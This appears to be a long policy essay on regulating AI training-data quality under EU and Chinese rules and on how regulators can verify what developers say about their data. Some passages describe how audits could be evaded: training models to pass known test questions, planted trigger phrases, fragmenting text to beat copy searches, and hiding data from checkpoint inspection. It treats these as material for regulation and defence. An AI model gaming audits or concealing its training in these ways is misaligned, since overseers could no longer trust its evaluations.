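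Suppose a bank removes everything that could identify a borrower from its old loan records. The GDPR no longer applies to the records, because it covers only personal data. A model trained on the records can still treat newcomers to the country as bad risks if the bank rarely lent to them. The GDPR's accuracy rule would not solve this problem even if it applied, because it concerns whether the information about each person is correct, and every record can be correct even when the collection leaves out most of the people the model will judge.

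By the time Hacker published *AI in EU Law* (2026), the AI Act had become law, and data protection law had become a larger obstacle to training. The EU's highest court had ruled that data count as sensitive if someone can infer from them, for example, a person's religion or health. Large training sets usually contain such data, and a commercial developer can seldom get explicit consent from everyone in them. Hacker concludes that most commercially relevant training is almost impossible to do lawfully in the EU. He calls a Cologne court's contrary judgment in a case about Meta "spectacularly misguided".

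He supports the European Commission's proposal for an exemption, but would limit it to what is necessary for training or modifying a model in sectors with large social benefits. Developers would have to use state-of-the-art methods to find and remove sensitive data. His other proposals deal with payments to copyright holders and liability for false outputs. The quality of data sets, which was central to his 2021 article, plays little part in them.

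### From "free of errors" to "the best extent possible"

The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act required the data sets used for high-risk systems to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". Critics said nobody could comply. Liza, in *Challenges of Enforcing Regulations in Artificial Intelligence Act*, cites Fiazza, who pointed out that data for medical robots would have to cover rare diseases and unusual anatomy. Martin Ebers and colleagues also thought the requirement was impossible to enforce and feared it would hold back innovation.

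Liza objects that the draft told developers to assess in advance how much data they needed, although no theory gives that number. Traditional statistics predicts that a model with more weights than training examples will fit those examples too closely and do badly on new cases, yet large neural networks often do well. Developers therefore use rules of thumb, such as a multiple of the number of inputs. Liza argues that nobody can tell whether a data set is complete without knowing how much data is enough. It is also unclear what would count as an error in a collection of unlabelled text.

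A developer can partly make up for the lack of a theory by training a model on a tenth of the data, then a quarter, half and all of it. If the error rate falls from 14% to 11%, then 10.2% and 10.1%, more data of the same kind will probably help little. The overall error rate wouldn't show whether the data lack a certain kind of borrower, so the developer would also need separate results for each group.

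Lawmakers softened the text in the final version, which Davenport (2025) quotes in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*. Data sets must be relevant and "sufficiently representative", and they must be free of errors and complete, but only "to the best extent possible". The standard applies "in view of the intended purpose", and a combination of data sets can meet it. The developer must still assess how much data it needs, but the final text omits the word "prior". Hacker's 2026 chapter still quotes the old wording as the law.

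Article 10 also regulates how developers manage their data. For a bank that trains a credit model, the main duties might work out like this:

| Article 10 requires the bank to | Possible example |
|---|---|
| Know the origin of the data and why someone first collected it | A phone company gathered the payment records to send bills, not to judge borrowers |
| State what it assumes the data measure | It treats a missed payment as a sign of financial trouble, though some people simply changed banks |
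| Look for harmful biases and take steps to correct them | The model overestimates the risk of lending to newcomers |
| Identify gaps in the data and ways to fill them | It has no repayment records for people it refused |
| Take account of the place and setting of use | It trained the model on French borrowers but will use it in Poland |

The bank could obtain the missing repayment records by lending to a random selection of people whom the model would refuse. If it made 1,000 loans of €2,000 each and 15% of the borrowers repaid nothing, the experiment would cost about €300,000. Without these records, the bank would have broken the law under the 2021 wording, but under the softer final text it can argue that its data are as complete as possible, and a regulator has to decide whether €300,000 is too much to require.

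### Who has to comply

Article 10 applies to providers of high-risk systems. According to Hacker, providers of general-purpose models must document their training data, publish a summary of it and have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. If training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the law presumes that the model poses a systemic risk. Its provider must then also evaluate it, test it against attacks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

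None of these duties sets a standard for the data. The technical documentation has to cover how the provider cleaned its data and looked for biases, but a provider that did both badly could comply by describing its methods accurately.

A bank that assesses loan applications with a general-purpose model still has a high-risk system. Under the Act, as reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider can be a company that develops a system and puts it into service under its own name, including for its own use. Under Article 25, a company also becomes the provider if it puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use. The bank, or the software firm that built the loan tool, is therefore responsible under Article 10, rather than the developer of the underlying model.

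If the bank trained the model further on 50,000 of its own loan files, Article 10 clearly covers those files. It is less clear whether the article also covers the trillions of tokens the model's developer used. The Act defines training data as data used to train a system "through fitting its learnable parameters", which fits the developer's data too. But under Article 10(6), the quality rules apply only to the test data if developing a system involves no training. A bank that only wrote instructions for a finished model could claim to have done no training.

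Under the stricter reading, the bank must ensure the quality of data it has never seen. Article 25 helps somewhat by requiring the supplier and the bank to agree in writing on the information and technical access the bank needs to comply. Under the looser reading, nobody has a duty to ensure the quality of most of the data used to train the model. The bank would still have to test the system on suitable loan files, where a bias against some applicants would most likely show up.

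### What changed in 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Article 10 and other duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. The regulation gives late technical standards as a main reason, along with delays in setting up national authorities. Steptoe notes that the regulation did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models.

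The regulation also changed who may use sensitive data to look for bias. A bank that wants to know whether its model treats Muslim and Christian borrowers differently may need to know each borrower's religion, but the GDPR generally forbids the use of such data. The original Act made an exception for providers of high-risk systems. A new Article 4a extends the exception to companies that use those systems, and to the providers and users of other AI systems and models. Article 4a already applies, so companies can test their systems before Article 10 takes effect.

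Under these conditions, a company must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough to correct the bias. It must also limit access to the data, replace names with codes or protect identities in a similar way, record why it needs the data, and delete them once it has corrected the bias.

The first of these conditions could rule out some uses. A bank can test whether a mention of religion changes a decision by inventing pairs of loan files, so it doesn't need anyone's real religion. But it does need real data to find out whether the model refuses more Muslims because of something correlated with religion, such as where they live. The company must also keep other parties from accessing the data, which seems to prevent it from sharing the data with an outside auditor.

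Article 4a allows companies newly covered by the exception to use the data to look for bias, but it does not require them to do so.

### Standards still in preparation

Since 1985, many EU product laws have set general requirements and left the technical detail to standards bodies. A company that follows a harmonised standard gets what the European Ombudsman calls a "presumption of conformity", meaning that the authorities start by assuming it complies. If there is no standard, each bank has to decide for itself what "sufficiently representative" means, without knowing whether the regulator will agree.

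The draft standard for data sets is prEN 18284. StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI (prEN 18284)* says the standard defines ways to measure representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness. Davenport, who leads the working group, outlined a June 2025 version that follows a data set from planning and collection through labelling and release to retirement. That version also covers tampered data and how to keep test data independent in meaning from training data. For example, if two members of a household applied for the same loan, using one application for training and the other for testing would make the model look better than it is.

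A separate draft, prEN 18283, covers bias. In June 2025, the working group was still asking for help on how to measure bias. It had not tried to write a standard for the use of sensitive data, partly because its members did not know how to standardise phrases such as "strictly necessary".

*AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025), from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), reports that the Commission blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025), the two standards bodies responsible, decided that a draft can skip its final vote if the earlier consultation goes well. They will address comments from that consultation in the next edition, so companies may have to follow a first edition with faults that experts have already pointed out.

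Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, still listed both drafts as under development in July 2026. EN 18286, a standard for companies' quality-management systems, had come out by then. According to Genorma's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-2* (2024), an international standard also provides measures of data quality and guidance on reporting the results, and the European bodies were considering adopting it unchanged. A company using these measures would still have to decide which results were good enough.

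### China's pass marks

China has set numerical standards for training-data quality. In February 2024, its national committee for cybersecurity standards, TC260, published *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), also known as TC260-003. It applies to companies that offer generative AI to the public in China. These companies assess their own data and models or hire someone to do it, then submit the results when they register the service with the authorities. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), builds on TC260-003 and took effect on 1 November 2025.

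| What the company checks | Limit | Status in the 2025 standard |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of data, before and after collection | Reject it if more than 5% of its content is illegal or "unhealthy" | Requirement |
| At least 4,000 random items, by hand | At least 96% must be free of faults | Reference method in an appendix |
| At least 10% of all items, by keywords, classifiers or similar tools | At least 98% must be free of faults | Reference method in an appendix |
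| The model's answers to test questions | At least 90% must be free of faults | Requirement, with the test method in an appendix |

A source can be a website's domain, a supplier or an open data set. The 2025 standard applies both the manual and the software checks separately to text, images, audio and video. The higher pass mark for software makes sense if software misses more faults than people do. If 3% of the items are faulty and the software detects half of them, it will report 1.5% as faulty, and the data will pass both checks.

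Both documents list 31 kinds of fault:

- Eight are violations of "socialist core values". The list starts with inciting people to overthrow the socialist system and includes harming the country's image, separatism, terrorism, pornography, and false and harmful information.
- Nine are forms of discrimination, for instance by ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health.
- Five are commercial, such as infringing copyright or revealing trade secrets.
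- Seven harm other people's rights, including their privacy and reputation.
- Two are serious inaccuracy and unhelpfulness, which count only for services that need to be especially safe, such as medical advice. The 2025 standard added financial information to these services.

The limit for sources does not cover the last two. An accurate page about official corruption could therefore count as a fault because it harms the country's image, while an ordinary page with the wrong interest rate would usually pass.

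China issued a companion standard on training data at the same time. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024), a Georgetown University research centre's translation of the draft, notes that the draft's idea of safety includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. The final text, SAMR's *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能预训练和优化训练数据安全规范* (2025), is meant for developers' own assessments and for outside assessors. Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Data Security Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-training Standards* reports that developers must label their data with its sources, such as web addresses and data set names. An investigator who found a fault could use these labels to trace it to a supplier.

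Under the pass marks, a collection of ten billion documents could pass the manual check with 400 million faulty ones. Every fault also counts equally, so a sexist joke weighs as much as an image of child abuse. Images of child abuse are so rare in web collections that a sample of 4,000 would almost certainly contain none.

The Chinese and European rules hardly overlap. China's standards cover a public chatbot but not a credit model that a bank uses internally, which falls under Article 10. Article 10 covers the chatbot only if someone uses it for a purpose on the high-risk list.

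### Whether bad data makes bad models

Regulating data quality makes most sense if bad data makes models behave badly. The connection is direct in a credit model, because a debt collector's false reports of default can train the model to reject applicants who would repay.

The evidence is weaker for large language models. Coalson and colleagues removed the tenth of documents that scored highest for toxic output, but this reduced toxic output only slightly. Developers can also change a model's behaviour in later stages of training, so a model trained on abusive text will not necessarily produce it.

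But some bad data does harm however the model behaves. A person whose passport or CV is in a training set has lost some privacy even if no model ever repeats it. Hacker adds that removing one person's data or one author's work from a finished model is close to impossible with current methods. That is a good reason to check for such material before training.

For fairness, the usual demand is that the data represent the people the model will judge. Representative data are not enough to make a model fair. Suppose a bank's records include 1,000 borrowers with short credit histories, in the same proportions as its future applicants. Of these, 900 have lived in the country all their lives, and 10% of them defaulted. The other 100 are newcomers with good records abroad, and only 3% of them defaulted. If the model sees only the length of the credit history, it gives everyone in the group the average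 risk:

(90 + 3) / 1,000 = 9.3%

A bank that refuses anyone whose predicted risk is above 6% will turn away all the newcomers, although their real risk is 3%. The records are correct and representative, but the model lacks an input, such as a foreign credit record, that would distinguish the newcomers from the others.

Representative data are not always necessary either. If newcomers and lifelong residents with equally long credit histories defaulted at the same rate, a model trained only on residents would also be accurate for newcomers. Reweighting can also correct a skewed dataset that includes enough records of the people it underrepresents.

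However, the bank cannot know that the two groups default at the same rate unless it has data on both. Representative data is therefore needed most for testing. Article 10 covers test data as well as training data. It also requires a separate search for bias, so it does not treat a representative data set as proof of fairness.

### Defining and measuring quality

A legal duty also needs a definition of quality. European law ties quality to a system's intended purpose, which works for a credit model because its purpose is clear. A general-purpose model has no single purpose, and text such as threats can be bad for one use but good for another. This may be the best argument for exempting general-purpose models from Article 10.

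China's list of faults shows that a state can define bad content without reference to a purpose. It also shows the danger, because the state can include its critics' writing. A democratic legislature could write a much shorter list of content that is bad for nearly any purpose, such as images of child abuse, stolen medical records and text planted to sabotage a model. Lawmakers could also require procedures such as recording sources and checking for tampering, whatever the model is for, as the draft European standard does for data sets in general.

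Liza objects that criteria nobody can measure are meaningless and easy to manipulate. This is a fair criticism of "complete", and to some extent of "free of errors" when the data are billions of web pages, but it is less convincing for other properties. Random samples can estimate how many documents contain personal information or are in Polish, though very rare faults require targeted searches. People disagree most about whether a text is harmful, so a pass mark for harmful content will depend on who reads it.

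A law could set limits for properties that people can measure reliably and, for the rest, require the developer to explain what it checked and what it found.

### What a duty would change

Developers already clean their data, because duplicates and garbled text make models worse. A legal duty matters for qualities that bring developers no commercial benefit, such as the privacy of people in the data or accurate treatment of small groups. Little evidence yet shows whether such a duty would work. Europe's duty does not apply before December 2027, and it will not cover older systems unless their design changes significantly. In China, companies including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei helped to draft the 2025 standard, so its limits are probably acceptable to them. CSET, which translated SAMR's standard, doubts that the authorities can enforce its stricter parts while Chinese companies compete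 so fiercely and release models so quickly.

Companies might also meet a numerical limit without improving their data much. Suppose 10% of a data set is faulty, and a company's software detects half of the faults. If the company deletes every item the software flags, 5 of every 95 remaining items are faulty, or 5.3%. If it then uses the same software for its official check, it will find no faults and report a pass rate of 100%. A check by hand would fail the data, provided that the readers recognised the faults. The result therefore depends heavily on whether someone other than the company reads the data.

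A limit on faults also encourages companies to delete too much. TC260's rules for a model's answers address the similar problem of refusing too many questions. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, but no more than 5% of those it should answer, including some about China's political system and history. The rules for training data have no comparable limit on deleting good text. They call for several sources in each language, but a company could meet that requirement and still delete most writing in a minority dialect. Europe's requirement that data be representative discourages such deletion, at least for high-risk systems.

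### Regulating outputs instead

Lawmakers could hold companies liable for what their models do instead of regulating the training data. Hacker's 2026 chapter proposes this for false statements by AI. He bases the proposal on a German law that makes drug manufacturers pay for serious harm from a medicine, even if they were not at fault, when the harm exceeds what medical science considers acceptable. An AI company would likewise pay if its model caused serious harm and made false statements more often than scientists consider acceptable. Regulators could set the acceptable rate for each use.

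This would leave companies free to choose the cheapest way of preventing harm, which might be better data, further training or an output filter. The EU took a similar approach in the 2026 regulation, which bans AI systems that generate child abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. A provider whose system was not designed for this can avoid the ban by having reasonable and adequate safeguards. The regulation's examples include "data cleaning", training the model to refuse and blocking certain requests.

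Rules on model outputs suit general-purpose models better than a duty of data quality, because someone can judge an output in its context. They also suit many complaints about lending, since a regulator can find discrimination by comparing a model's decisions on paired loan files.

Liability is less useful to Alice, the loan applicant. She would have to find out that the model had treated her wrongly, and a court might not regard the refusal of a small loan as serious harm. Tests can also miss behaviour that appears only rarely, such as when a prompt contains a phrase that an attacker planted in the training data. Rules about outputs don't help someone whose passport is never reproduced by a model but is in a training set that thousands of people have downloaded.

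## How regulators can check what developers disclose

Suppose a developer states that it trained a model only on Wikipedia and licensed news articles. A regulator can test the first part of that claim by choosing some Wikipedia articles and looking for signs that the model learned from them. It is much harder to test whether the developer used anything else, because the regulator does not know what other sources to look for. Shen and colleagues add that some facts leave no trace in a model, such as whether people consented to the use of their data or what the company paid the workers who labelled it.

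### The record of food labels

Supporters of disclosure often compare it to nutrition labelling. Shen and colleagues find the American experience with food discouraging. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed standard labels in 1973. When it tested a random sample of products in 1994, 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture nevertheless stopped random checks, and between 1998 and 2008 the FDA obtained only two court injunctions against misleading labels. Under federal law, competitors can sue over a false label but consumers cannot. The juice company POM Wonderful, for example, sued Coca-Cola over its claims about pomegranate juice.

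Someone who buys access to a model gets no training data to analyse, whereas a laboratory can check a vitamin claim about juice by testing a bottle of it. Rival developers may also be reluctant to sue each other if, as Warso and Keller believe, they all train on much the same material.

### Guessing whether a document was in the data

Membership inference uses a model's behaviour to estimate whether a particular document was in its training set. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) tested it on models that sort cases into categories, including one trained on hospital discharge records, where a correct guess could reveal that someone had been a patient.

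The test for whether a text was in a model's training data relies on the model's loss, a measure of its error, which tends to be lower on text it has seen. A low loss is not enough evidence, because simple sentences are easy for any model to predict. Better versions of the test therefore compare the loss with a reference, such as another model's loss on the same text. In an invented example, a passage from a novel has a loss of 2.4 on the suspect model and 2.9 on the other. The gap of 0.5 is some evidence that the suspect model was trained on the passage.

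Researchers usually grade such tests by their AUC, the chance that a test scores a randomly chosen document from the training set higher than a randomly chosen document from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tried five methods on models with up to 12 billion weights whose training data is public. No method reached 0.6 except on computer code, where the best result was about 0.72. They give two main reasons. Developers usually show a large model each document only about once, so each has little effect on the model. Documents outside the training set also have a lot in common with those inside it. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in the Wikipedia articles kept out of training also appeared somewhere in the training data. Some earlier studies reported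 much better results, but they compared old documents with ones published after training, so the methods may only have been distinguishing old text from new.

In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models to test whether a stronger method would do better. For each model under test, they trained 128 others on random halves of the same collection, then compared the loss on a document between models trained on it and models that were not. No regulator could afford to do this for a leading commercial model. Even so, the AUC stayed below 0.7 under typical training conditions, and for the largest model, with about a billion weights, it was 0.553. It rose to 0.797 when they trained a smaller model on the same data ten times, so documents that a developer repeats many times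 are easier to detect.

One of these tests was tried on a collection of documents, half of which were in the training set. Of the 1,000 documents it rated most likely to be in the set, 713 were. If only one in ten of the books that authors complain about was used in training, evidence of the same strength would raise the chance that a given book was used from 10% to about 22%. For many documents, the test's result could also change if the model were trained again with the data in a different random order.

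Testing many documents together works better than testing one, as Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*. Suppose that documents from the training set score 0.2 standard deviations higher on average than other documents. For one document, that gives an AUC of about 0.56. The average score of 400 unrelated documents has a standard deviation one-twentieth as large, so the same difference is now four standard deviations. A newspaper with a large archive therefore has a better chance of detecting that its work was used in training than a writer with one short story.

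### Why a high score is not proof

A court would want to know how often a membership inference test wrongly indicates that a developer used a text. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that nobody can establish this rate for a commercial model. Measuring it would require training the same model many times without the text, which costs too much and requires data and methods that the developer keeps secret.

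Regulators can't reliably tell whether a model was trained on a published text by comparing that text with unpublished drafts. Zhang, Das and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random and could equally have called him Leo Osborne. A model that wasn't trained on the novels would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because the name appears in the encyclopaedia articles, reviews and fan sites in its training data. The test would then wrongly indicate that the developer had used the novels.

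The developer can also challenge the test in court. Rezaei and Liu (2022) found in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* that such tests often flag documents that merely resemble something in the training set. The developer could show a judge several of these mistakes, which would make the auditor's other findings less credible too.

A publisher can avoid these problems by planting a random code before the developer collects the data. Suppose a news site picks one code from a million possibilities and hides it in a web page where no reader will see it. Later, an investigator ranks all the possible codes by the model's loss on each. If the model never saw the page, the real code's position is a matter of luck, so

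chance that the real code ranks in the top *k* of *N* ≤ *k* / *N*

If the code ranks in the top 10, the chance of a false accusation is at most 1 in 100,000. A regulator could check a developer's statement that its crawler obeys instructions not to copy by putting such codes on pages that carry the instruction. A negative result would prove little, since a code that the model saw only once may leave too faint a trace, and a filter may have removed the code as gibberish. The method also comes too late for a novel that is already online.

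A watermark works in a similar way. Software that writes or edits a text uses a secret random key to favour certain words, and a model trained on the text becomes slightly more likely to use the same words. Zhang, Das and colleagues report that investigators can detect this even if only 5% of the training text is watermarked. Few novelists would let software change their wording, but an AI company could watermark its own model's output and check whether a competitor trained on it.

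### What memorised passages prove

A model sometimes reproduces long stretches of its training text. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured this for 200 books and 14 models. They took short passages throughout each book and calculated the probability that the model would continue each one with exactly the next 50 tokens. Even if a model gives every correct token a probability of 90%, the probability of all 50 is only

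0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5%

Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as memorised if this figure was at least 0.1%. To check that this threshold was strict enough, they tested Meta's Llama models on four books published after the models were trained. In one of these books, the figure for every passage was at most a trillionth of the threshold, except for the copyright notice and popular quotations.

Most of the models had memorised little of most books, but with some exceptions. In Llama 3.1 70B, about 91% of the first Harry Potter novel lay in passages that the model would reproduce exactly at least once in a hundred attempts. The figure was 0.38% for *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, who sued Meta over its training data. Meta had trained the model on a collection that contained both books. Finding little memorised text from a book therefore does not show that the developer left it out of the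 training data.

Long memorised passages are strong evidence that the text was in the training data in some form, but not that the developer copied a particular file. Cooper and colleagues tested a Microsoft model that had not trained on whole copyrighted books, and it reproduced parts of a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates. Those parts were quotations from the Bible and from a speech by Barack Obama, which the model had probably learned from other sources.

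Reproducing a short passage is weaker evidence that a model was trained on that exact text than reproducing a long one. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained a model, found 50-token sequences that it could complete word for word, deleted every exact copy from the data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of them. When the researchers also deleted partial matches, the figure fell to about 1%. Most of the sequences that could still be completed had near-copies in the data or were so regular, like a counting sequence, that the model could work them out. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes a repeat of the experiment on another model, in which many of the memorised sequences were software licences and similar standard text. These explanations could not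 account for a model reproducing a nearly complete novel.

The same research shows how a developer could exploit a loose definition. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues cut a target text into short overlapping fragments and trained a model on data built from them. The model then reproduced the text, although the data contained no long passage from it. A developer who did this could truthfully say that a search had found no copy. Companies also use different standards for a match. OpenAI looked for 50 matching characters when it checked GPT-4's training data for overlap with test questions, while Meta looked for eight matching tokens for Llama 3. A regulator that asks whether a work was in the data should therefore specify what counts as a match and ask how the developer altered the text before training.

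### Clues in the list of tokens

Many developers publish their tokenizer, the table that divides text into numbered tokens, even if they keep the training data secret. They usually build the table by starting with single characters and repeatedly joining the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often. New tokens are numbered in the order they are created, so a low number indicates a common piece of text. If many fragments of Polish words have low numbers, the developer probably built the table from a lot of Polish.

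Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?*, use these numbers to estimate what percentage of the training data each type of text makes up. They build tokenizers from collections they can examine, measure how a token's number relates to its frequency, and apply that relationship to the tokenizer they are investigating. In controlled tests, the estimated shares of different languages were off by about 3% on average. They also tested the method on a real case, the SmolLM tokenizer, whose makers disclosed that the data was 87.3% educational web pages, 11.1% synthetic text and 1.6% computer code. The average error there was about 6%, which is less than one percentage point on a share of 11%.

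The method could help a regulator because few developers publish such figures. If its estimates differed greatly from what a developer has said, the regulator would have good reason to ask questions. The difference would not prove that the developer's statement was false, since a developer may build its tokenizer from different data than it uses to train the model, or use another company's tokenizer. The method works only for tokenizers built in the way described above, and it cannot detect a single book.

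### What inspectors can learn from inside

An auditor who can only send a model questions and read its answers has black-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats this as the minimum for any audit, and notes that the results show how the system actually behaves. Black-box access is enough, for example, to compare a model's decisions on paired loan files.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, explain the limits of auditing a model only by asking it questions. An auditor can easily miss a failure that only an unusual phrase triggers. A developer that knows the test questions can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. The auditor also can't tell whether the model gave a good answer itself or a filter blocked a bad one.

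Access to the weights allows other tests. An auditor who suspects that a bank's language model treats applicants differently by religion can try to predict each applicant's religion from the model's internal activity. If every method fails, that is better evidence of equal treatment than any number of good answers from the model. But these methods are imperfect, and predicting religion successfully would not by itself prove discrimination.

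To check claims about training data, an auditor mostly needs what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access, meaning the data, code, documents and internal test results. Researchers were able to find abuse images in LAION-5B because they had the data set. With the code, an auditor can also see which filters the developer ran and what they removed.

Developers worry that inspectors will leak their secrets. Casper and colleagues describe three kinds of protection:

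- Inspectors can run tests through a connection that never lets them copy the model. They could also write their tests using mock data and have the developer run them on the real data.
- They can work in a secure room at the company. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 experts to inspect nuclear facilities on site.
- The law can bind them to secrecy and forbid conflicts of interest, as it does for financial auditors.

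The second option is best for searching for undeclared data, because inspectors can follow up on what they find. If the developer runs the search instead, inspectors have to trust that it used the real data. Casper and colleagues point out that employees may be a greater risk to secrets than auditors, since competitors regularly recruit employees.

### The Commission's powers

The EU AI Act gives the European Commission two main powers to check providers of general-purpose models. Under Article 91, it can demand the technical documentation the Act requires and any additional information it needs to assess compliance. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself, either because that information is insufficient or to investigate systemic risks. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through a software connection or other technical means, "including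 source code". A provider that refuses access or gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks the same maximum fine as one that breaks the rules on public summaries.

Article 92 mentions source code but not training data. To search that data, the AI Office would probably have to argue that it counts as "additional information" under Article 91, which a provider could dispute. The Act is clearer about high-risk systems. Article 74 gives national authorities access to the data sets that providers used to train and test these systems, when the authorities need it for their work. An authority investigating a bank's credit model would therefore have a firmer right to see the loan records than the AI Office has to see a language model's training text.

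The AI Office sent its first formal requests in August 2026. The answers come from the developers themselves, so they still need checking. The threat of a fine makes a false answer riskier than a vague sentence in a public summary, but only if the AI Office has some chance of discovering that the answer is false.

Courts can also order an inspection. Shen and colleagues mention an American ruling that let data owners inspect a developer's training data for unauthorised use.

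### Proving which data produced a model

An inspection shows what is in the data that a developer hands over, but the developer could hand over a cleaned copy. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose a way to check that a given data set really produced a given model:

1. Before training, the developer computes a hash, or short code, for every item in the data and combines the hashes into a starting number for a random number generator.
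2. The generator sets the model's initial weights and the order of the data. Changing even one character of the data would produce a completely different order.
3. The developer trains the model and regularly saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints.
4. It gives the inspector the data, the code, the settings and the checkpoints.
5. The inspector recalculates the starting number and confirms the initial weights and the order of the data.
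6. For each segment of training, the inspector samples about 1% of the data and tests whether the model had just learned it.
7. The inspector repeats a few segments of training, chosen at random or because they look suspicious, and compares the resulting weights with the developer's.

Step 6 works because a model briefly remembers what it has just read. Choi and colleagues measure this as

memorisation = average loss on text kept out of training − loss on the item

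In an invented example, the loss on text kept out of training is 3.0. The loss on items from the ninth segment is also 3.0 at the eighth checkpoint, but falls to 2.9 at the ninth. Memorisation, the gap between the two losses, therefore rises from 0 to 0.1 when the model is supposed to have trained on that segment. If the developer had made up the ninth checkpoint or trained on something else, this rise would not appear.

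The new tests add about 1.3% to the computation needed for training, not counting the repeated segments. Choi and colleagues tried them mainly on a model with 124 million weights, and confirmed the memory effect on models with up to a billion. The tests detected when a developer had joined two training runs together to hide the first one's data, and when one had invented checkpoints to disguise the join. They also detected when a developer had skipped as little as 5% of the data it claimed to have used.

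Undeclared additions are harder to detect, because the inspector can't test whether the model has memorized unknown text. When Choi and colleagues secretly added computer code equal to 5% of one segment, step 6 showed nothing unusual. But the weights had changed more than expected, and repeating the segment confirmed the discrepancy. Repeating 20 random segments of a 1,000-segment training run takes 2% of the computation used for training. This gives the inspector an 88% chance of picking at least one altered segment if the developer hid data in 100 of them, but only about a 4% chance if it hid data in two. The odds improve if unusually large weight changes show which segments to repeat.

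A single book is too small to find in this way. In a run of 22 trillion tokens divided into 1,000 segments, a typical novel would make up about six millionths of one segment. Rerunning a segment never gives exactly the same weights, because the hardware behaves slightly differently each time, and the novel's effect would probably be lost among those differences. Choi and colleagues accept that their method cannot yet detect copyright violations or small amounts of text planted to sabotage a model. The method also does not cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own scored attempts, because that data does not exist before training begins. Many recent models go through this stage.

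The method works better for broader claims. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposes a public trust that would supply developers with training data and use checkpoints to verify that they had trained on nothing else. Without this check, a developer might train first on a private collection taken from the web and then on the trust's data. The paper notes that companies may be reluctant to hand over their checkpoints for commercial reasons. The inspector would also need hardware that could repeat parts of the training.

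Cryptography could in principle remove the need to trust an inspector with the data. The developer's computer would produce a mathematical proof that training on data with a certain hash had led to certain weights, and anyone could check the proof without seeing the data or the weights. Choi and colleagues considered such methods too slow to be practical in 2023, and Shen and colleagues still listed them as a subject for research in 2026. The proof would establish only which data produced the model, so someone would still have to look at the data, or obtain a further proof about its contents, to learn whether it included pirated novels.

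Publishing the hash alone takes much less work, and a developer could do it on the day it releases a model without revealing any of the data. If a court ordered an inspection three years later, the inspectors could confirm that nobody had altered the data since. They could not tell from the hash whether the developer had left something out before computing it.

### Which claims a regulator can settle

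| Method | Can confirm | Can refute | Cannot settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Nothing by itself, though a large collection may give a strong hint | Nothing by itself | Whether one document was in the data |
| Planted codes and watermarks | That the developer used marked text | A claim to have avoided the marked pages | Anything about unmarked text, or what a negative result means |
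| Long memorised passages | That the text was in the data in some form | A claim that no copy of the text was in the data | Which copy the developer used, or whether it left out a book that the model can't reproduce |
| Tokenizer | Roughly what the tokenizer's own data consisted of | Nothing by itself, though a mismatch justifies questions | Whether a particular work or small source was in the data |
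| Inspection of data and code | What the files contain and which filters the code applies | A claim that the files contain no item that the inspector finds | Whether the developer handed over everything |
| Proof of training data | That the declared data accounts for nearly all of the training it covers | A claim that hides or invents a large part of the data | Small additions, and stages such as reinforcement learning |

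In its summary for GPT-6 Astra, for instance, OpenAI claims that it excluded some websites known for piracy. The claim could be true even if the model can recite a novel, because the text might have come from another site. Inspectors could search the web addresses in OpenAI's records for the excluded sites, then search the training text for novels that those sites offered. If OpenAI had already published a hash of the data, they could also check that it had not altered the data before their visit. If OpenAI had deleted a small source from its records before computing the hash, these methods would probably miss it, and the AI Office would have to rely on a tip from an employee.
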